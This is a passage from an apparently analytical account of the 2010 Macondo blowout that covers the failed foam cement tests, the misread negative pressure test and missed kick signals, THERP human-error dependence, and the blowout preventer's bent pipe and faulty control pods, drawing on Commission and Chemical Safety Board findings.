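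After the blowout, the oil company Chevron tested the cement recipe nine times for the Commission. None of the tests produced a stable foam, and in six of them solids settled out of the cement even before foaming. Chevron used the same kinds of ingredients as Halliburton but not the same batch, because the batch at Macondo sank with the rig. All nine tests were done in one laboratory with one supply of materials, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent failures would be. But three of Halliburton's own four tests had also failed, bringing the total to 12 of 13. Bartlit's team concluded that the foam in the well was "very likely unstable". Richard Vargo, a Halliburton cementing expert, testified that he would not choose to use this cement.

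### Why BP sent the evaluation crew home

Engineers can check cement in the annulus by running a log, in which a tool sends sound through the casing and records how it rings. Casing with solid cement behind it sounds duller than casing with fluid behind it. BP had a crew from the oilfield services company Schlumberger waiting on the rig to run the log, at a cost of about $128,000.

BP's engineers had decided beforehand to run the log only if the crew lost fluid while cementing. The crew saw full returns and what looked like the right rise in pressure, and the second plug landed on time. BP judged the job a success at 7:30 on the morning of 20 April, and the Schlumberger crew left by helicopter at about 11:15 without running the log, which probably saved eight hours.

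Full returns showed that the cement had not drained into the rock, but not whether it had left channels of mud, mixed with mud or lost its nitrogen. The pressure rose by only about 100 psi, a change one expert called "nearly unreadable". The first plug had landed nine barrels early, a possible sign that mud had leaked past it.

BP's engineers designed the job to avoid losing cement, then judged it by whether they had lost any. The check therefore depended on the design of the barrier it was meant to test. Pumping slowly and using little cement increased the chance of full returns, the sign that no cement had been lost. Those choices also made the cement more likely to fail in ways that full returns could not reveal.

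Most operators would not have run a log at this stage either. Logs work best once the cement has fully hardened, which can take more than 48 hours, so waiting for a reliable one might have delayed BP by far more than eight hours. A log also cannot detect cement in the shoe track. But it could have found channels in the annulus, and Bartlit's team thought BP should have run one because the cement job was unusually risky and BP was about to rely on it alone.

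### Which choices the fragile rock explains

BP's best defence is that it faced a hard engineering problem and had to accept one risk to reduce another. The short circulation, the slow pumping and the small volume of cement fit this defence well, because all three reduced the pressure on rock that had cracked 11 days earlier. They may well have worked, since the crew lost no cement. An engineer with no budget or deadline might have made the same choices.

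The defence only partly justifies using foam. Lighter cement did protect the rock, but BP and Halliburton had been planning to use foam since February, and Morel first suggested it because it might make the cement stronger over the life of the well. The cracked rock gave them another reason to keep that plan, but it didn't justify pumping foam that had failed its tests.

The need to limit pressure on the rock counts against BP's decision on the centralizers. Gagliano's simulation predicted that mud channels would force the cement higher up the remaining space, and the taller column would put more pressure on the rock. Walz had ordered the extra 15 centralizers largely for that reason. BP also considered a liner because it would have reduced the risk of losing cement. Waiting for a foam test or running a log would have put no pressure on the rock.

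BP did not necessarily make all these other choices to save money. Guide feared a jammed casing, the long string had advantages during the well's life, and operators normally leave the log until later. The failure to look at the foam tests seems more like neglect than an attempt to save money.

BP had reason to distrust the cement, even though the fragile rock explains some of the choices behind it. Bartlit's team found no sign that anyone at BP had listed all the risks together or asked how likely the job was to succeed overall. A representative of another major oil company told the team that his firm would not have counted this cement as a barrier in the annulus even after a successful negative pressure test. The rock explains much of the cement's weakness, but not why BP then planned to remove the mud with no other barrier in place below the BOP.

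### Why the cement failed and which way the oil came up

BP concluded in its *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) that nitrogen had probably escaped from the foamed cement in the annulus and let oil and gas through. Halliburton blamed the shortage of centralizers, which it said had left channels of mud. Each company blamed the part of the job for which the other was mainly responsible. Bartlit's team accepted neither account as proven and doubted that anyone would ever know the exact cause.

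The companies also disagreed about the route the oil and gas took. They could have risen through the annulus and past the seal at the wellhead, or entered the bottom of the casing and come up the inside. Many experts first assumed the flow came up the annulus, the more common path. BP's and Transocean's investigators came to favour the inside of the casing, while Halliburton continued to argue that pressure might have lifted the seal and let oil out through the annulus.

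The physical evidence is strongly against Halliburton here. When BP recovered the top of the casing in October 2010, the outside looked almost new, and a white mark made before installation was still visible. Inside, the flow had almost worn away ridges an eighth of an inch deep. The fluid in the annulus was still about as dense as the mud the crew had left there. Halliburton relied on a pressure drop at the end of the cement job, but its own simulation had predicted one.

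If the oil came up the inside of the casing, it probably got past the cement in the annulus and then through the shoe track. BP's theory doesn't easily explain the second step, because the cement meant for the shoe track contained no nitrogen. Mud could have spoiled that cement, but Chevron found that it still hardened adequately with 25 percent mud mixed in. The recipe might have been unstable even without foam, but similar unfoamed cement higher in the annulus seems to have set. Nitrogen could also have escaped from the foamed cement on the way down and left gaps in the cement pumped behind it, though the pumping data showed no sign of this.

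BP counted the float valves as another barrier in the shoe track. Weatherford, which made them, said they were only there to keep cement from flowing back, and several senior people at BP agreed.

The casing itself may also have broken near the bottom. After the pressure dropped on 19 April, Bob Kaluza, one of BP's well site leaders, said he was afraid they had "blown something higher up". A break before the cement job could have sent the cement to the wrong place. Bartlit's team thought a break unlikely but could not rule one out below the second plug, where the casing test at noon on 20 April did not reach. BP's engineers had discussed the possibility the day before and decided to go ahead because they expected later pressure tests to reveal any leak.

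## The misread pressure test and the missed signs of inflow

BP's team had "determined mistakenly", as the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council put it, that the cement job had succeeded. The negative pressure test could have corrected the mistake. It repeatedly showed a leak over about three hours, but the people reading it persuaded themselves that there was no leak. They then removed the mud and missed the inflow that followed.

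### A plan that took the mud out first

BP's plan for temporary abandonment followed from a decision about a lockdown sleeve, a fitting that holds the top of the casing down in the wellhead once a well is producing. Operators normally leave the sleeve for a later rig to install. BP gave the job to the Deepwater Horizon, which could do it faster, and decided to install the sleeve last so that other work would not damage it.

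Fitting the sleeve took 100,000 pounds of downward force, which the engineers planned to get from the weight of about 3,000 feet of drill pipe hanging below it. To make room for the pipe, they lowered the planned position of the upper cement plug to 3,300 feet below the seabed, which was unusually deep. They also thought cement set better in seawater than in mud, so the crew would have to replace the mud with seawater down to that depth before setting the plug.

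Bartlit's team accepted that several of these decisions may have made sense on their own. Together, they left the bottom cement as the only physical barrier inside the casing while the crew removed the mud with the BOP open. BP's engineering rules required two independent mechanical barriers, each tested separately, in every path from the reservoir to the surface. Under the plan, the crew would have set the second barrier only after the most dangerous part of the work.

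BP had several ways around this. Drill collars, which are heavier sections of pipe, could have supplied the force with a much shorter string. BP had used them to set plugs at about 1,500 and 1,600 feet in two other Gulf wells, and had some on the Deepwater Horizon by 17 April. Guide said they weren't used because the crew already had other heavy pipe assembled, and putting the collars together would take time and might injure someone. The crew could also have set the plug in mud, added another plug lower down, or put heavier mud in the bottom of the well. If they had closed the BOP around the drill pipe beforehand, it would already have been in place as a barrier and wouldn't have depended on somebody noticing a kick in time. Bartlit's team conceded that most of the industry would have thought this too cautious, but considered it justified at Macondo.

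The engineers settled the plug's position and the test procedure late. Brian Morel's draft of 12 April put the plug 933 feet below the seabed and omitted the negative pressure test, which he added after one of BP's well site leaders reminded him. On 14 April he moved the plug to 3,300 feet and scheduled the test for after it was set, which would have tested the plug instead of the bottom cement. He reversed that order the next day. After the regulator approved the plan on 16 April, Morel realised that the test he had described would not lower the pressure as far as the abandonment would. The team discussed running two tests. On the morning of 20 April, Guide decided on a single test, to be run partway through replacing the mud. The rig's crew first saw the final sequence at 11 a.m. that day.

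Bartlit's team found no formal risk assessment of any of these changes. It also thought it was impossible to know whether the changes contributed to the blowout, since the test the crew ran was good enough to reveal the leak. BP's engineers were more clearly at fault for never writing down what pressures to expect, what would count as a pass, or what to do if the test failed. The most detailed procedure came from Leo Lindner, a mud engineer at M-I SWACO, who was working out how much fluid to pump. Bob Kaluza, the BP well site leader on the day shift, later admitted, "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails."

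### Reading the test

To prepare, the crew lowered the drill pipe to 8,367 feet. They pumped a thick separating fluid, or spacer, followed by seawater, to push the mud up past the BOP. They then closed one of the BOP's rubber rings around the drill pipe. The ring was supposed to hold up the heavy fluid in the riser, so that only the lighter seawater in the drill pipe pressed down on the well below.

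The next step was to open a valve at the top of the drill pipe and bleed off any leftover pressure. In a sealed well, a few barrels of water come out, the flow stops and the pressure falls to zero. After that, the pressure stays at zero if the crew closes the valve, and nothing more comes out if they leave it open.

The crew could also measure the pressure through the kill line, a pipe about three inches wide that runs from the rig to the BOP. Bartlit's team compared the drill pipe and the kill line to two straws in the same glass of water. With both pipes full of seawater and open to the well, they should have shown the same pressure.

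| Time | What the crew did | What the gauges showed | What a sealed well would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:53 p.m. | Closed the ring around the drill pipe | Drill pipe at 2,325 psi | About 1,600 psi |
| 4:55 p.m. | Set both pipes to 1,250 psi and opened the kill line to the well | Drill pipe rose to 1,400 psi; kill line fell to 645 psi | Both steady at 1,250 psi |
| 4:58 p.m. | Bled the drill pipe, then closed it | Fell only to 266 psi, then rose to 1,262 psi | Zero, and no rise |
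| 5:26 p.m. | Bled the drill pipe again, then closed it | Fell to zero, then rose to at least 773 psi | Zero, and no rise |
| 5:53 p.m. | Bled the well through the kill line, then closed it | Drill pipe fell almost to zero, then rose to 1,400 psi | Zero, and no rise |
| From 6:40 p.m. | Bled the kill line and watched it for 30 minutes | Kill line at zero; drill pipe still at 1,400 psi | Both at zero |

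The readings at 4:53 and 4:55 suggested that some of the spacer, which was nearly twice as dense as seawater, was still below the BOP. They did not yet indicate a problem with the cement. Christman, a speaker whose analysis was reported by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), gave the starting pressure as 2,250 psi and reached the same conclusion about the spacer. The crew could have opened the ring, pumped in more seawater to clear the spacer and started again. Nobody in the drill shack, the driller's cabin, seems to have calculated what the pressure should have been.

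At 4:58 the crew could not bleed the pressure below 266 psi, or 260 in Bartlit's later account. Three witnesses remembered 23 to 25 barrels of water coming out, far too much for a closed well. But at about 5:10 the fluid in the riser was dropping, and men used a flashlight to see how far. Spacer was leaking down past the rubber ring, which gave the crew an innocent explanation. Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's most senior manager on the rig, had them squeeze the ring tighter, and the level held.

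The leak past the ring was real and could have explained the bad reading, but it couldn't explain the next one, which came after the crew had fixed the leak. At 5:26 about 15 barrels came out when a calculation would have predicted three to five, and the pressure climbed to 773 psi before the crew bled it again. Bartlit's team concluded that, with the ring sealed, only failed cement could explain this. By the end of the following attempt, the drill pipe pressure was 1,400 psi, roughly what later analysis predicted for a well with no cement at the bottom.

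### The "bladder effect"

The 1,400 psi reading worried people. Near the end of his shift, Kaluza discussed it in the drill shack with Don Vidrine, the BP well site leader who was about to replace him. Transocean's toolpusher Jason Anderson, driller Dewey Revette and assistant driller Stephen Curtis were also there, as was Lee Lambert, a BP trainee.

According to the BP men, Anderson said the pressure came from a "bladder effect". He said heavy mud in the riser was pressing down on the rubber ring, and the ring was passing that pressure into the well below. He told the others this happened all the time, and Revette said he had seen it too. Lambert asked about it and accepted the answer.

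Every industry expert whom Bartlit's team consulted said there was no such effect. Even if the effect existed, bleeding the pipe would have released the pressure permanently. The theory also does not explain the later pressure difference between the drill pipe and the kill line, because pressure passed into the well from above should have reached both.

The surviving evidence for this conversation comes only from BP's side, in Lambert's testimony and notes of BP's interviews with Kaluza and Vidrine, neither of whom would speak to the Commission's investigators. Anderson, Revette and Curtis were dead, and Transocean disputes the account. BP had an interest in attributing the idea to a Transocean employee. But Kaluza was still defending the bladder effect in an email to BP's managers after the blowout, which suggests he believed it, whoever thought of it first.

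Vidrine was not satisfied and insisted on another test through the kill line. This may have been partly because BP had told the regulator that it would use the kill line, but Bartlit's team thought he was also worried about the drill pipe. Less than a barrel came out of the kill line, and for the next half hour the crew saw no flow or pressure. Vidrine told BP's interviewers that he went on talking about the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it "humorous".

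The kill line result alone was a pass, but two open pipes into one well cannot hold steady at 0 and 1,400 psi when both contain the same fluid. One of them had to be blocked, closed or full of something else. A blocked drill pipe could have trapped old pressure, but the crew had watched this pressure fall to zero and climb back, so the zero on the kill line was the reading to distrust. Vidrine accepted the test as a success at about 8 p.m., apparently without anyone having called the engineers in Houston for advice.

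### Leftover material in the kill line

The kill line may have shown no flow because BP's spacer had clogged it. After the rock cracked on 9 April, M-I SWACO had mixed two batches of thick fluid in case the crew needed to plug more cracks. BP did not need them, and would otherwise have had to ship them ashore and treat them as hazardous waste. But an exemption in the waste law let operators dump water-based drilling fluid overboard once it had been through a well, so BP had the two batches combined and used them as spacer.

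The mixture was an unusual spacer. Its density was 16 ppg, compared with 8.6 ppg for the seawater meant to push it upwards, so some of it probably sank back through the water. BP used 454 barrels, when 200 would normally be enough. The material was designed to plug cracks, and M-I SWACO had warned that it could congeal in narrow openings. Bartlit's team found no evidence that anyone in the industry had ever used or tested such a mixture as spacer.

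All the parties agree that spacer got below the BOP during the test, but it is less certain that the spacer blocked the kill line. The crew may have left a valve closed by mistake. The line could also have been blocked by undisplaced mud or by gas hydrates, ice-like solids that form when gas meets cold water under pressure.

If the spacer was responsible, the kill line test was a much weaker check than it seemed. Vidrine had switched the test to a different pipe, but the spacer that had confused the earlier readings was still in the well, close to where the kill line joined it. For an independent check, the crew also needed to clear the spacer. They could have done this before starting again at 6:40, but nothing in the record suggests that they considered it.

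### From 8:02 to 9:49 p.m.

After the test, the crew opened the ring and began pumping in seawater to push the mud out of the riser. They could monitor the rig's mud tanks (called pits), the flow rates and the drill pipe pressure. They could also do a flow check, which meant stopping the pumps and seeing whether fluid still came out.

The volume of fluid in the pits is usually the most reliable sign of a kick, but the crew had made it difficult to read. They were pumping seawater straight from the ocean, so the pits filled whether or not the well was leaking. Someone had to work out how much water had gone in and subtract it by hand. At 8:28 p.m. the crew started emptying a small tank into the returning flow. At 8:34 they simultaneously sent the returns to a different pit, drained other equipment into the pits that had been receiving them, and began refilling the small tank. Nobody told Joseph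 Keith, Sperry's mudlogger, that the returns were going to a different pit. At least one of the two cranes available on deck was also in use, and crane movement can rock the rig and disturb the flow readings.

Some of this work had to happen then, but the crane work and the preparations for cleaning the pits could have waited. The crew could also have run the seawater through the pits before pumping it into the well, which would have let them see a gain directly. Bartlit's team could not establish whether anyone did the subtraction. The crew seems not to have measured one pit before emptying others into it, which suggests that by then nobody was tracking the volumes.

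The well became underbalanced at about 8:50. Until about 9 p.m. there was probably nothing to see.

At 9:01 the drill pipe pressure, which had been falling steadily as seawater replaced the mud, started to rise. It went from 1,250 to 1,350 psi in seven minutes while the pumps ran at a constant rate, probably because oil and gas were pushing heavy mud up around the pipe. The change was small on a display of trend lines, but the pressure should have been falling. Keith had just stepped out for about ten minutes. When he returned, he looked back over the data and saw nothing wrong.

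The crew stopped the pumps at 9:08 to check the returning fluid for oil before dumping the spacer into the sea. With the pumps off, flow from the well should have stopped, so this was a chance to catch the kick. Fluid kept coming out for about a minute longer than the rig normally took to drain, and the drill pipe pressure rose by about 250 psi over six minutes. Keith checked the video of the flow line and saw no flow. He may have looked too briefly, the flow may have been too slight to see, or the crew may already have diverted it. At around 9:10 the crew routed the returns overboard, bypassing the pits, the camera, the gas sensors and Sperry's flow sensor. Transocean had another sensor that could still measure the flow, but its data were lost when the rig sank.

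The pumps started again at 9:14, which hid the pressure signal. Four minutes later a relief valve on one pump blew, and Revette sent men to repair it.

At 9:27 the crew opened a valve that someone had left closed, and they could read the kill line pressure again. It was about 800 psi, while the drill pipe pressure was roughly 2,500 psi. Revette and Anderson noticed the difference, and at 9:30 they shut off the pumps to investigate. Over the next five and a half minutes the drill pipe pressure climbed by 550 psi. Revette had a man bleed it off, but when the valve was closed again the pressure rose quickly by about another 600 psi.

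Revette and Anderson still did not do a flow check. David Young, the ship's chief mate, had come to ask about the cement plug and found the two men concerned but calm. Anderson told him it would take a little longer to sort out. Between 9:40 and 9:43 mud came up onto the rig floor, and the crew closed the ring in the BOP, but gas had already risen above it. The first explosion followed at 9:49.

Bartlit's team strongly emphasized the pause at 9:30. The oil and gas had not yet entered the riser, and the men had at least ten minutes, far longer than the BOP needed to close. The simultaneous operations help to explain why nobody saw the signals at 9:01 and 9:08, but they do not explain the failure at 9:30, when the pumps were off and the two most responsible people on the rig floor were watching the pressure rise.

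### One belief at several checks

*Disastrous Decisions*, a book on the blowout by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, examines why people made the errors they did, according to a review from SPE. People seem to have misread the pressure test and missed the kick largely because they carried the belief that the cement was sound from one check to the next.

Bartlit's team concluded that the people on the rig believed the well was sealed before they began the test, and kept proposing explanations until the readings fitted that belief. Afterwards they told others the result without the readings. When Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston, spoke to Vidrine at 8:52 p.m., Vidrine told him that they had resolved some problems with the test. Hafle had the rig's data on his screen. At 9:20 Randy Ezell, Transocean's senior toolpusher, asked Anderson how the test had gone. "It went good," Anderson replied,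 according to the National Commission. Hafle and Ezell had the experience to question the 1,400 psi reading, but each was told the test had gone well before he had any reason to look at the data.

Relaxing after a passed test is reasonable up to a point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cement job in ten leaks and the test misses one leak in ten. A pass then cuts the probability of a leak from 10 percent to about 1 percent, so a crew that looks first for other causes of a strange reading will usually be right. At Macondo the test had failed, and the crew watched the well as if a leak had become less likely, even though the test readings meant that one was nearly certain.

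The pressures at 9:27 also resembled those at the end of the test, with high pressure on the drill pipe and low pressure on the kill line. Ninety minutes earlier, the same men had seen this warning, agreed that such a difference was harmless, and decided to go ahead. No witness heard them mention the bladder effect again, so it is uncertain whether they relied on that explanation a second time.

A lack of information made the belief harder to correct. BP had not properly explained to Transocean how risky the cement job was, or stressed that the test was the only check on the only barrier. Transocean argued that a warning would have made its crew more alert. Bartlit's team doubted that it would have helped during the last hour, because the crew would probably have dismissed it once they thought the test had passed. A warning seems more likely to have helped a few hours earlier, because people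 who knew that the cement was doubtful would have had an obvious explanation for the pressure reading other than the bladder effect.

Shared belief only partly explains the error. Neither company had a standard procedure for a negative pressure test, and Transocean did not train its crews to interpret one. If none of the men in the drill shack knew what the readings meant, each might have got the answer wrong alone. Missing training would then be a common cause, and the remedy would be to teach them. Vidrine's behaviour, however, points to shared belief. He doubted the result for some time, until his colleagues' confidence and a kill line that may have been blocked apparently combined to remove his doubt.

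### A formula for dependent human error

Human-reliability analysts have a standard way to estimate how much one mistake raises the probability of the next. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in 1983 in a handbook for the NRC that describes a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). The analyst starts with p, the probability that a person would fail at a task considered on its own. If someone has already failed at a related earlier task, the analyst picks one of five levels of dependence between the two:

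| Dependence | Probability of the next failure | If p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

Under high dependence, if the first person fails, the probability that the second also fails is halfway between p and 1, as if the second person copied the first person's judgement half the time and made a fresh one the other half. With p = 0.01, three checks, each highly dependent on the one before, all fail with probability 0.01 × 0.505 × 0.505, or about once in 390 times, compared with once in a million if they were independent.

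Analysts choose the level of dependence by considering, among other things, whether the same people do the tasks in the same place and close together in time. The drill pipe and kill line tests meet all these conditions, so an analyst would probably rate their dependence as high or complete. Keith sat in another room, worked for another company and had his own screens, so an analyst might rate his dependence on the drill crew lower.

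The formula cannot show that dependence at Macondo was high, because the analyst assumes this at the start, and for any small p the answer is then close to a half. We also don't know p for an untrained crew reading this test, and it may have been far above 0.01. If p was 0.5, high dependence would raise the probability of a second misreading only to 0.75. The crew would then misread both tests 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if the readings were independent, and most of the danger would come from their poor chance of reading either test correctly. THERP supports the more modest point that repeating a check with the same people in the same room adds little protection, even if each of them is usually right.

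### Two other kicks

The Macondo crew's response to an earlier kick gives some idea of how believing the well was sound changed their behaviour. The well took that kick on 8 March, while the Deepwater Horizon was still drilling. Revette, Curtis, Keith and Donald Clark, the other assistant driller, were all on duty, as they would be on 20 April. Oil or gas flowed in for 30 minutes before the trends became obvious enough for the drill crew to notice. They then stopped the pumps, did a flow check and shut the well in.

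On 20 April inflow began at about 8:50, and Revette and Anderson stopped the pumps at 9:30, so they were not dramatically slower to notice something odd than the crew had been in March. But they left out the flow check that the crew had done then, though they evidently knew how to do one. The two events are not fully comparable, because the pits are easier to monitor during drilling and crews expect kicks while they drill. Bartlit's team cites a 2001 study of 48 deepwater kicks in the Gulf, only one of which occurred during the abandonment of a well. Even so, Guide had told BP's well site leaders after the March kick to "up their game", and he later conceded that the extra attention had lasted until about the time of the negative pressure test.

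A different Transocean crew had a similar experience in the North Sea on 23 December 2009. They had passed a negative pressure test and were replacing mud with seawater, and the routing of the fluids made the pits hard to monitor. Then a valve they had already tested failed. The crew attributed the signs of a kick to other work on the rig, and oil and gas came up onto the drill floor and into the sea. But they shut the well in before it became a full blowout.

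The investigation of that incident found that the passed test had "blinkered" the crew. Unlike at Macondo, nobody seems to have misread the test, and the valve failed afterwards. Confidence in a tested barrier was apparently enough to weaken the monitoring that should have backed it up, even with a different crew and a different kind of barrier. Transocean briefed its North Sea staff and posted a short notice on a system open to the whole fleet, but did not tell the other crews about it. Bartlit's team found no evidence that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon had seen the notice.

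The North Sea crew's recovery also shows that a missed kick did not have to end in disaster. Their belief delayed their response but did not prevent it, so the dependence was strong but not complete. Two incidents are too few to estimate a probability, especially since investigators write reports about crews who missed a kick after a passed test and seldom about those who caught one promptly. But the two incidents make it harder to explain the inattention at Macondo as a peculiarity of the men on duty that night.

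## The blowout preventer

BP and Transocean both required two barriers in a well, and both counted an open blowout preventer (BOP) as one of them. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), the companies assumed that the crew could close the BOP if a kick occurred, or that an automatic system would close it if the crew lost control. BP's abandonment plan depended on this assumption.

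On 20 April the BOP seems to have stopped the flow for a few minutes. It then failed to seal the well because the drill pipe inside it had bent, leaving part of the pipe out of reach of the blades meant to cut it. Investigators agree on where the pipe was but disagree about what bent it and whether the blades closed within minutes of the explosion or some 34 hours later.

### The stack and its controls

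The BOP had been on the Deepwater Horizon since the rig entered service in 2001. From top to bottom, these parts could close on the well:

| Part | Number | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Annular preventer | 2 | Squeeze a rubber ring around pipe of almost any shape, or across an empty hole |
| Blind shear ram | 1 | Cut drill pipe and seal the well |
| Casing shear ram | 1 | Cut thicker pipe and casing, but not seal the well |
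| Pipe ram | 3 | Seal around pipe from 3½ to 6⅝ inches across, but not an empty hole |

A crew normally closes an annular preventer first, because it fits around almost anything. Pipe rams hold more pressure, but they seal only the space around the drill pipe, and oil and gas can still come up inside the pipe. The blind shear ram was the only part that could cut the pipe and close the whole well in one movement. It was not designed to cut a tool joint, the thick threaded end where two lengths of pipe meet.

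The controls had more duplication. Buttons in the driller's cabin and on the bridge sent signals down cables to two control pods on the BOP, one yellow and one blue. Each pod had its own set of solenoid valves, which open when current runs through a wire coil and let pressurised fluid drive the rams. Each pod also had two computers, each controlling its own coil on every valve, so that one coil could open the valve if the other failed. In an emergency each computer ran on its own 9-volt battery, but both coils shared a single 27-volt battery.

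The crew could close the blind shear ram with a button. They could also press the emergency disconnect, which was meant to close the ram and then release the riser so the rig could move away. An automatic system, the deadman, was designed for a disaster that cut the rig off from the BOP. Once the crew had armed it, it would close the ram if the pods lost power and communication from the rig, contact with each other, and hydraulic pressure. The autoshear would close the ram if the upper section of the BOP separated from the lower. Engineers could also send down a remotely operated submarine to work some of the controls from outside.

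All these routes led to the same ram. A second pod protects against a broken wire in the first, but it doesn't help if the ram closes on pipe it can't cut.

### What people activated, and what happened

| Time | Action or event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April, about 9:43 p.m. | The crew closes the upper annular preventer. | It leaks. |
| About 9:47 p.m. | The crew closes one or two pipe rams. | Drill pipe pressure jumps from 1,200 to 5,730 psi. |
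| About 9:49 p.m. | The first explosion cuts the rig's power. | The deadman's conditions are probably met. |
| 9:52 to 9:56 p.m. | A crew member presses the emergency disconnect. | The riser stays attached. |
| 22 April, 2:45 a.m. | A submarine cuts cables and hydraulic lines to set off the deadman. | The well keeps flowing. |
| 22 April, 7:30 a.m. | A submarine sets off the autoshear. | The well keeps flowing. |
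| 27 and 29 April | Submarines apply over 5,000 psi to the blind shear ram. | The pressure holds, so the ram is either shut or stuck. |
| 29 April | The casing shear ram cuts the pipe. | The oil takes a different path through the BOP. |

The annular preventer had to close on an extreme flow. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* (2014), by the consultancy Engineering Services, estimates the flow at 40 to 100 barrels a minute by the time mud erupted onto the rig floor. The flow probably eroded the preventer's rubber ring before it could seal. A good seal would have raised the drill pipe pressure above 5,000 psi, but the pressure only fluctuated between about 400 and 1,800 psi.

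The pipe rams have similar rubber but close faster, and the sudden rise in pressure at 9:47 suggests that at least one of them sealed. But the BOP could not stop the gas already above it from reaching the rig. The crew had also closed a diverter at the top of the riser, which sent the flow to a tank for separating gas from mud. The flow overwhelmed the tank within moments, and gas spread over the rig.

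The emergency disconnect came too late. In its report for the government, *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (2011), Det Norske Veritas concluded that the explosion had most probably damaged the cables to the pods. A witness saw lights flashing on the panel, which meant the sequence had started, but nobody reported a steady light, which would have shown a step was complete.

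### What bent the pipe

Salvage crews raised the BOP on 4 September 2010 and took it to a NASA site in New Orleans. There, Det Norske Veritas scanned the rams with lasers and worked out how eight recovered pieces of drill pipe had fitted together. The blind shear ram's blades had caught only part of the pipe. The rest lay to one side, between the steel blocks that carried the blades, and the blocks jammed as they flattened it.

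Three of the firm's investigators then refined a computer model of the cut, after Cameron found that it had supplied drawings of a slightly different ram. Kenney, Levett and Thompson (2011), in *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer*, an addendum to the main report, calculated that only about three quarters of the pipe was in the path of the blades. In the refined model, the blocks stopped 2.8 inches short of closing, even at a higher pressure than the BOP could supply. The earlier model had given 2 inches. The investigators stressed that their conclusion was based on the damaged metal and did not depend on the model.

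They thought the flow of oil and gas had bent the pipe by pushing it upwards until a tool joint jammed against the upper annular preventer. Lower down, a pipe ram kept the pipe from moving sideways but let it slide up. With its top fixed and a force pushing from below, the pipe bowed between the two, like a plastic ruler when its ends are pressed together. On this account, the pipe most likely bent as soon as the well began to flow, and any later attempt to close the blades would have trapped it.

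The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's consultants calculated that the flow alone was too weak to do this at any time before the rig sank. They argued that high pressure inside the pipe contributed. No pipe is perfectly straight, so the wall on the outside of a slight curve is a little longer than the wall on the inside. The same pressure pushes on a larger area there, which tends to increase the curve. Above a certain pressure, the pipe is no longer stiff enough to resist and it buckles. Engineers add this effect to the force squeezing the pipe from its ends:

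effective compression = C + pᵢAᵢ − pₒAₒ

Here C is the force from the ends, pᵢ and pₒ are the pressures inside and outside the pipe, and Aᵢ and Aₒ are the areas of the circles formed by its inner and outer walls. If the inner circle has an area of 18 square inches, every extra 1,000 psi inside the pipe counts as another 18,000 pounds of compression.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks the pressure difference at Macondo arose when the pipe ram sealed at 9:47, the crew's one success. The ram trapped the well's pressure below it, but the drill pipe ran through the ram and carried that pressure up past the blades. Outside the pipe, the only pressure came from the weight of the fluid in the riser, and it was falling as the riser emptied onto the rig. On this account, the pipe buckled within minutes, and just after the explosion the deadman closed the blades on it, which punctured the pipe and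 reopened the well.

The Board has the better explanation of the force. Engineers already allow for effective compression when they design pipelines, well casing and risers. A contractor working for Transocean suggested it for this pipe in 2011, but Transocean left it out of its own explanation. Kenney and his colleagues rejected internal pressure as a cause, but they considered only whether it could distort a pipe with walls of uneven thickness, and they measured the walls and found them even. The Board's mechanism needs only a slight curve in the pipe, so their measurement doesn't count against it.

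The evidence about which pipe ram the crew closed is less clear. The consultants calculated that the pipe would have bent about as far as it did if only the middle ram was closed, and that closing the upper ram as well would have kept it straighter than that. But Det Norske Veritas found the upper ram closed and believed it had been closed before the emergency disconnect. The consultants suggest that seawater pressure pushed it shut later. This is possible, but their calculation supports the theory only if the upper ram did close later.

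Kenney and colleagues also considered whether the rig had dragged the pipe sideways. The rig drifted more than 1,500 feet to the north-east early on 21 April, but this should have bent the pipe towards the south side of the BOP, and the blades trapped it on the north side. They found no damage from debris. They couldn't rule out that the pipe above the BOP had sagged under its own weight after the explosion. The consultants estimated that, for this to bend the pipe, a closed ram would have had to grip it tightly enough to support about 178,000 pounds. Informal industry reports put the grip at 10,000 to 30,000 pounds, but the consultants found no documented tests. The Board asked BP and Cameron for data on the grip, but neither supplied any.

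### When the blades closed

The timing depends largely on whether the deadman could work, and both pods had electrical faults. In the blue pod, the 27-volt battery was too weak to open the valve for the blind shear ram. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board traced this to missing or disconnected wires, which would have falsely signaled that the rig had lost power. The pod would then have switched to its battery and drained it before the accident. Transocean argued that the battery drained after the pod fired successfully, but the Board did not accept this.

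In the yellow pod, someone had miswired the same valve. When current ran through both of its coils, their magnetic fields opposed each other and the valve stayed shut. This should have disabled the deadman, which switches on both coils at once.

Det Norske Veritas at first found almost the reverse. In its tests, the valve opened when both coils had power and behaved erratically with only one. The firm called the claim that the deadman had completed its sequence "at best questionable". It thought the blades had more probably closed on 22 April, when the submarine set off the autoshear, though it did not rule out that the deadman had closed them. Video from that morning shows the autoshear's plunger moving, and the autoshear did not depend on the pods.

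A court ordered a second round of tests in 2011. These showed that, because the switches on the test equipment were misleading, the engineers had powered both coils when they thought they were powering one, and one when they thought they were powering both. When reinterpreted, the results were consistent with the faulty wiring. The valve always opened with one coil powered and, with one exception, stayed shut with both powered. Det Norske Veritas also ran these tests, but the order did not allow it to interpret them. The court excluded the Board, which obtained the results later.

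The wiring still didn't explain why the yellow pod had closed the blades in all three full tests of the deadman, though slowly the first time. The second round suggested that the reason was a failed battery, one of two 9-volt batteries in the pod. Without it, one computer could not switch on its coil, so the other coil could open the valve unopposed. The Board thinks the battery gave out during the first full test, which would explain the slow closing. To check the explanation, the Board miswired a similar valve in 2012. The valve stayed shut while both coils had power and opened when testers cut power to one.

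The Board thinks the battery was already too weak on 20 April, because the tests took place at about 70°F and batteries produce less power in the cold. The water on the seabed was near 36°F, although heat from the electronics may have kept the inside of the pod at about 60°F. But the battery could have been stronger on the night of the blowout, because the tests came almost a year later, after the pod had spent more months on the seabed.

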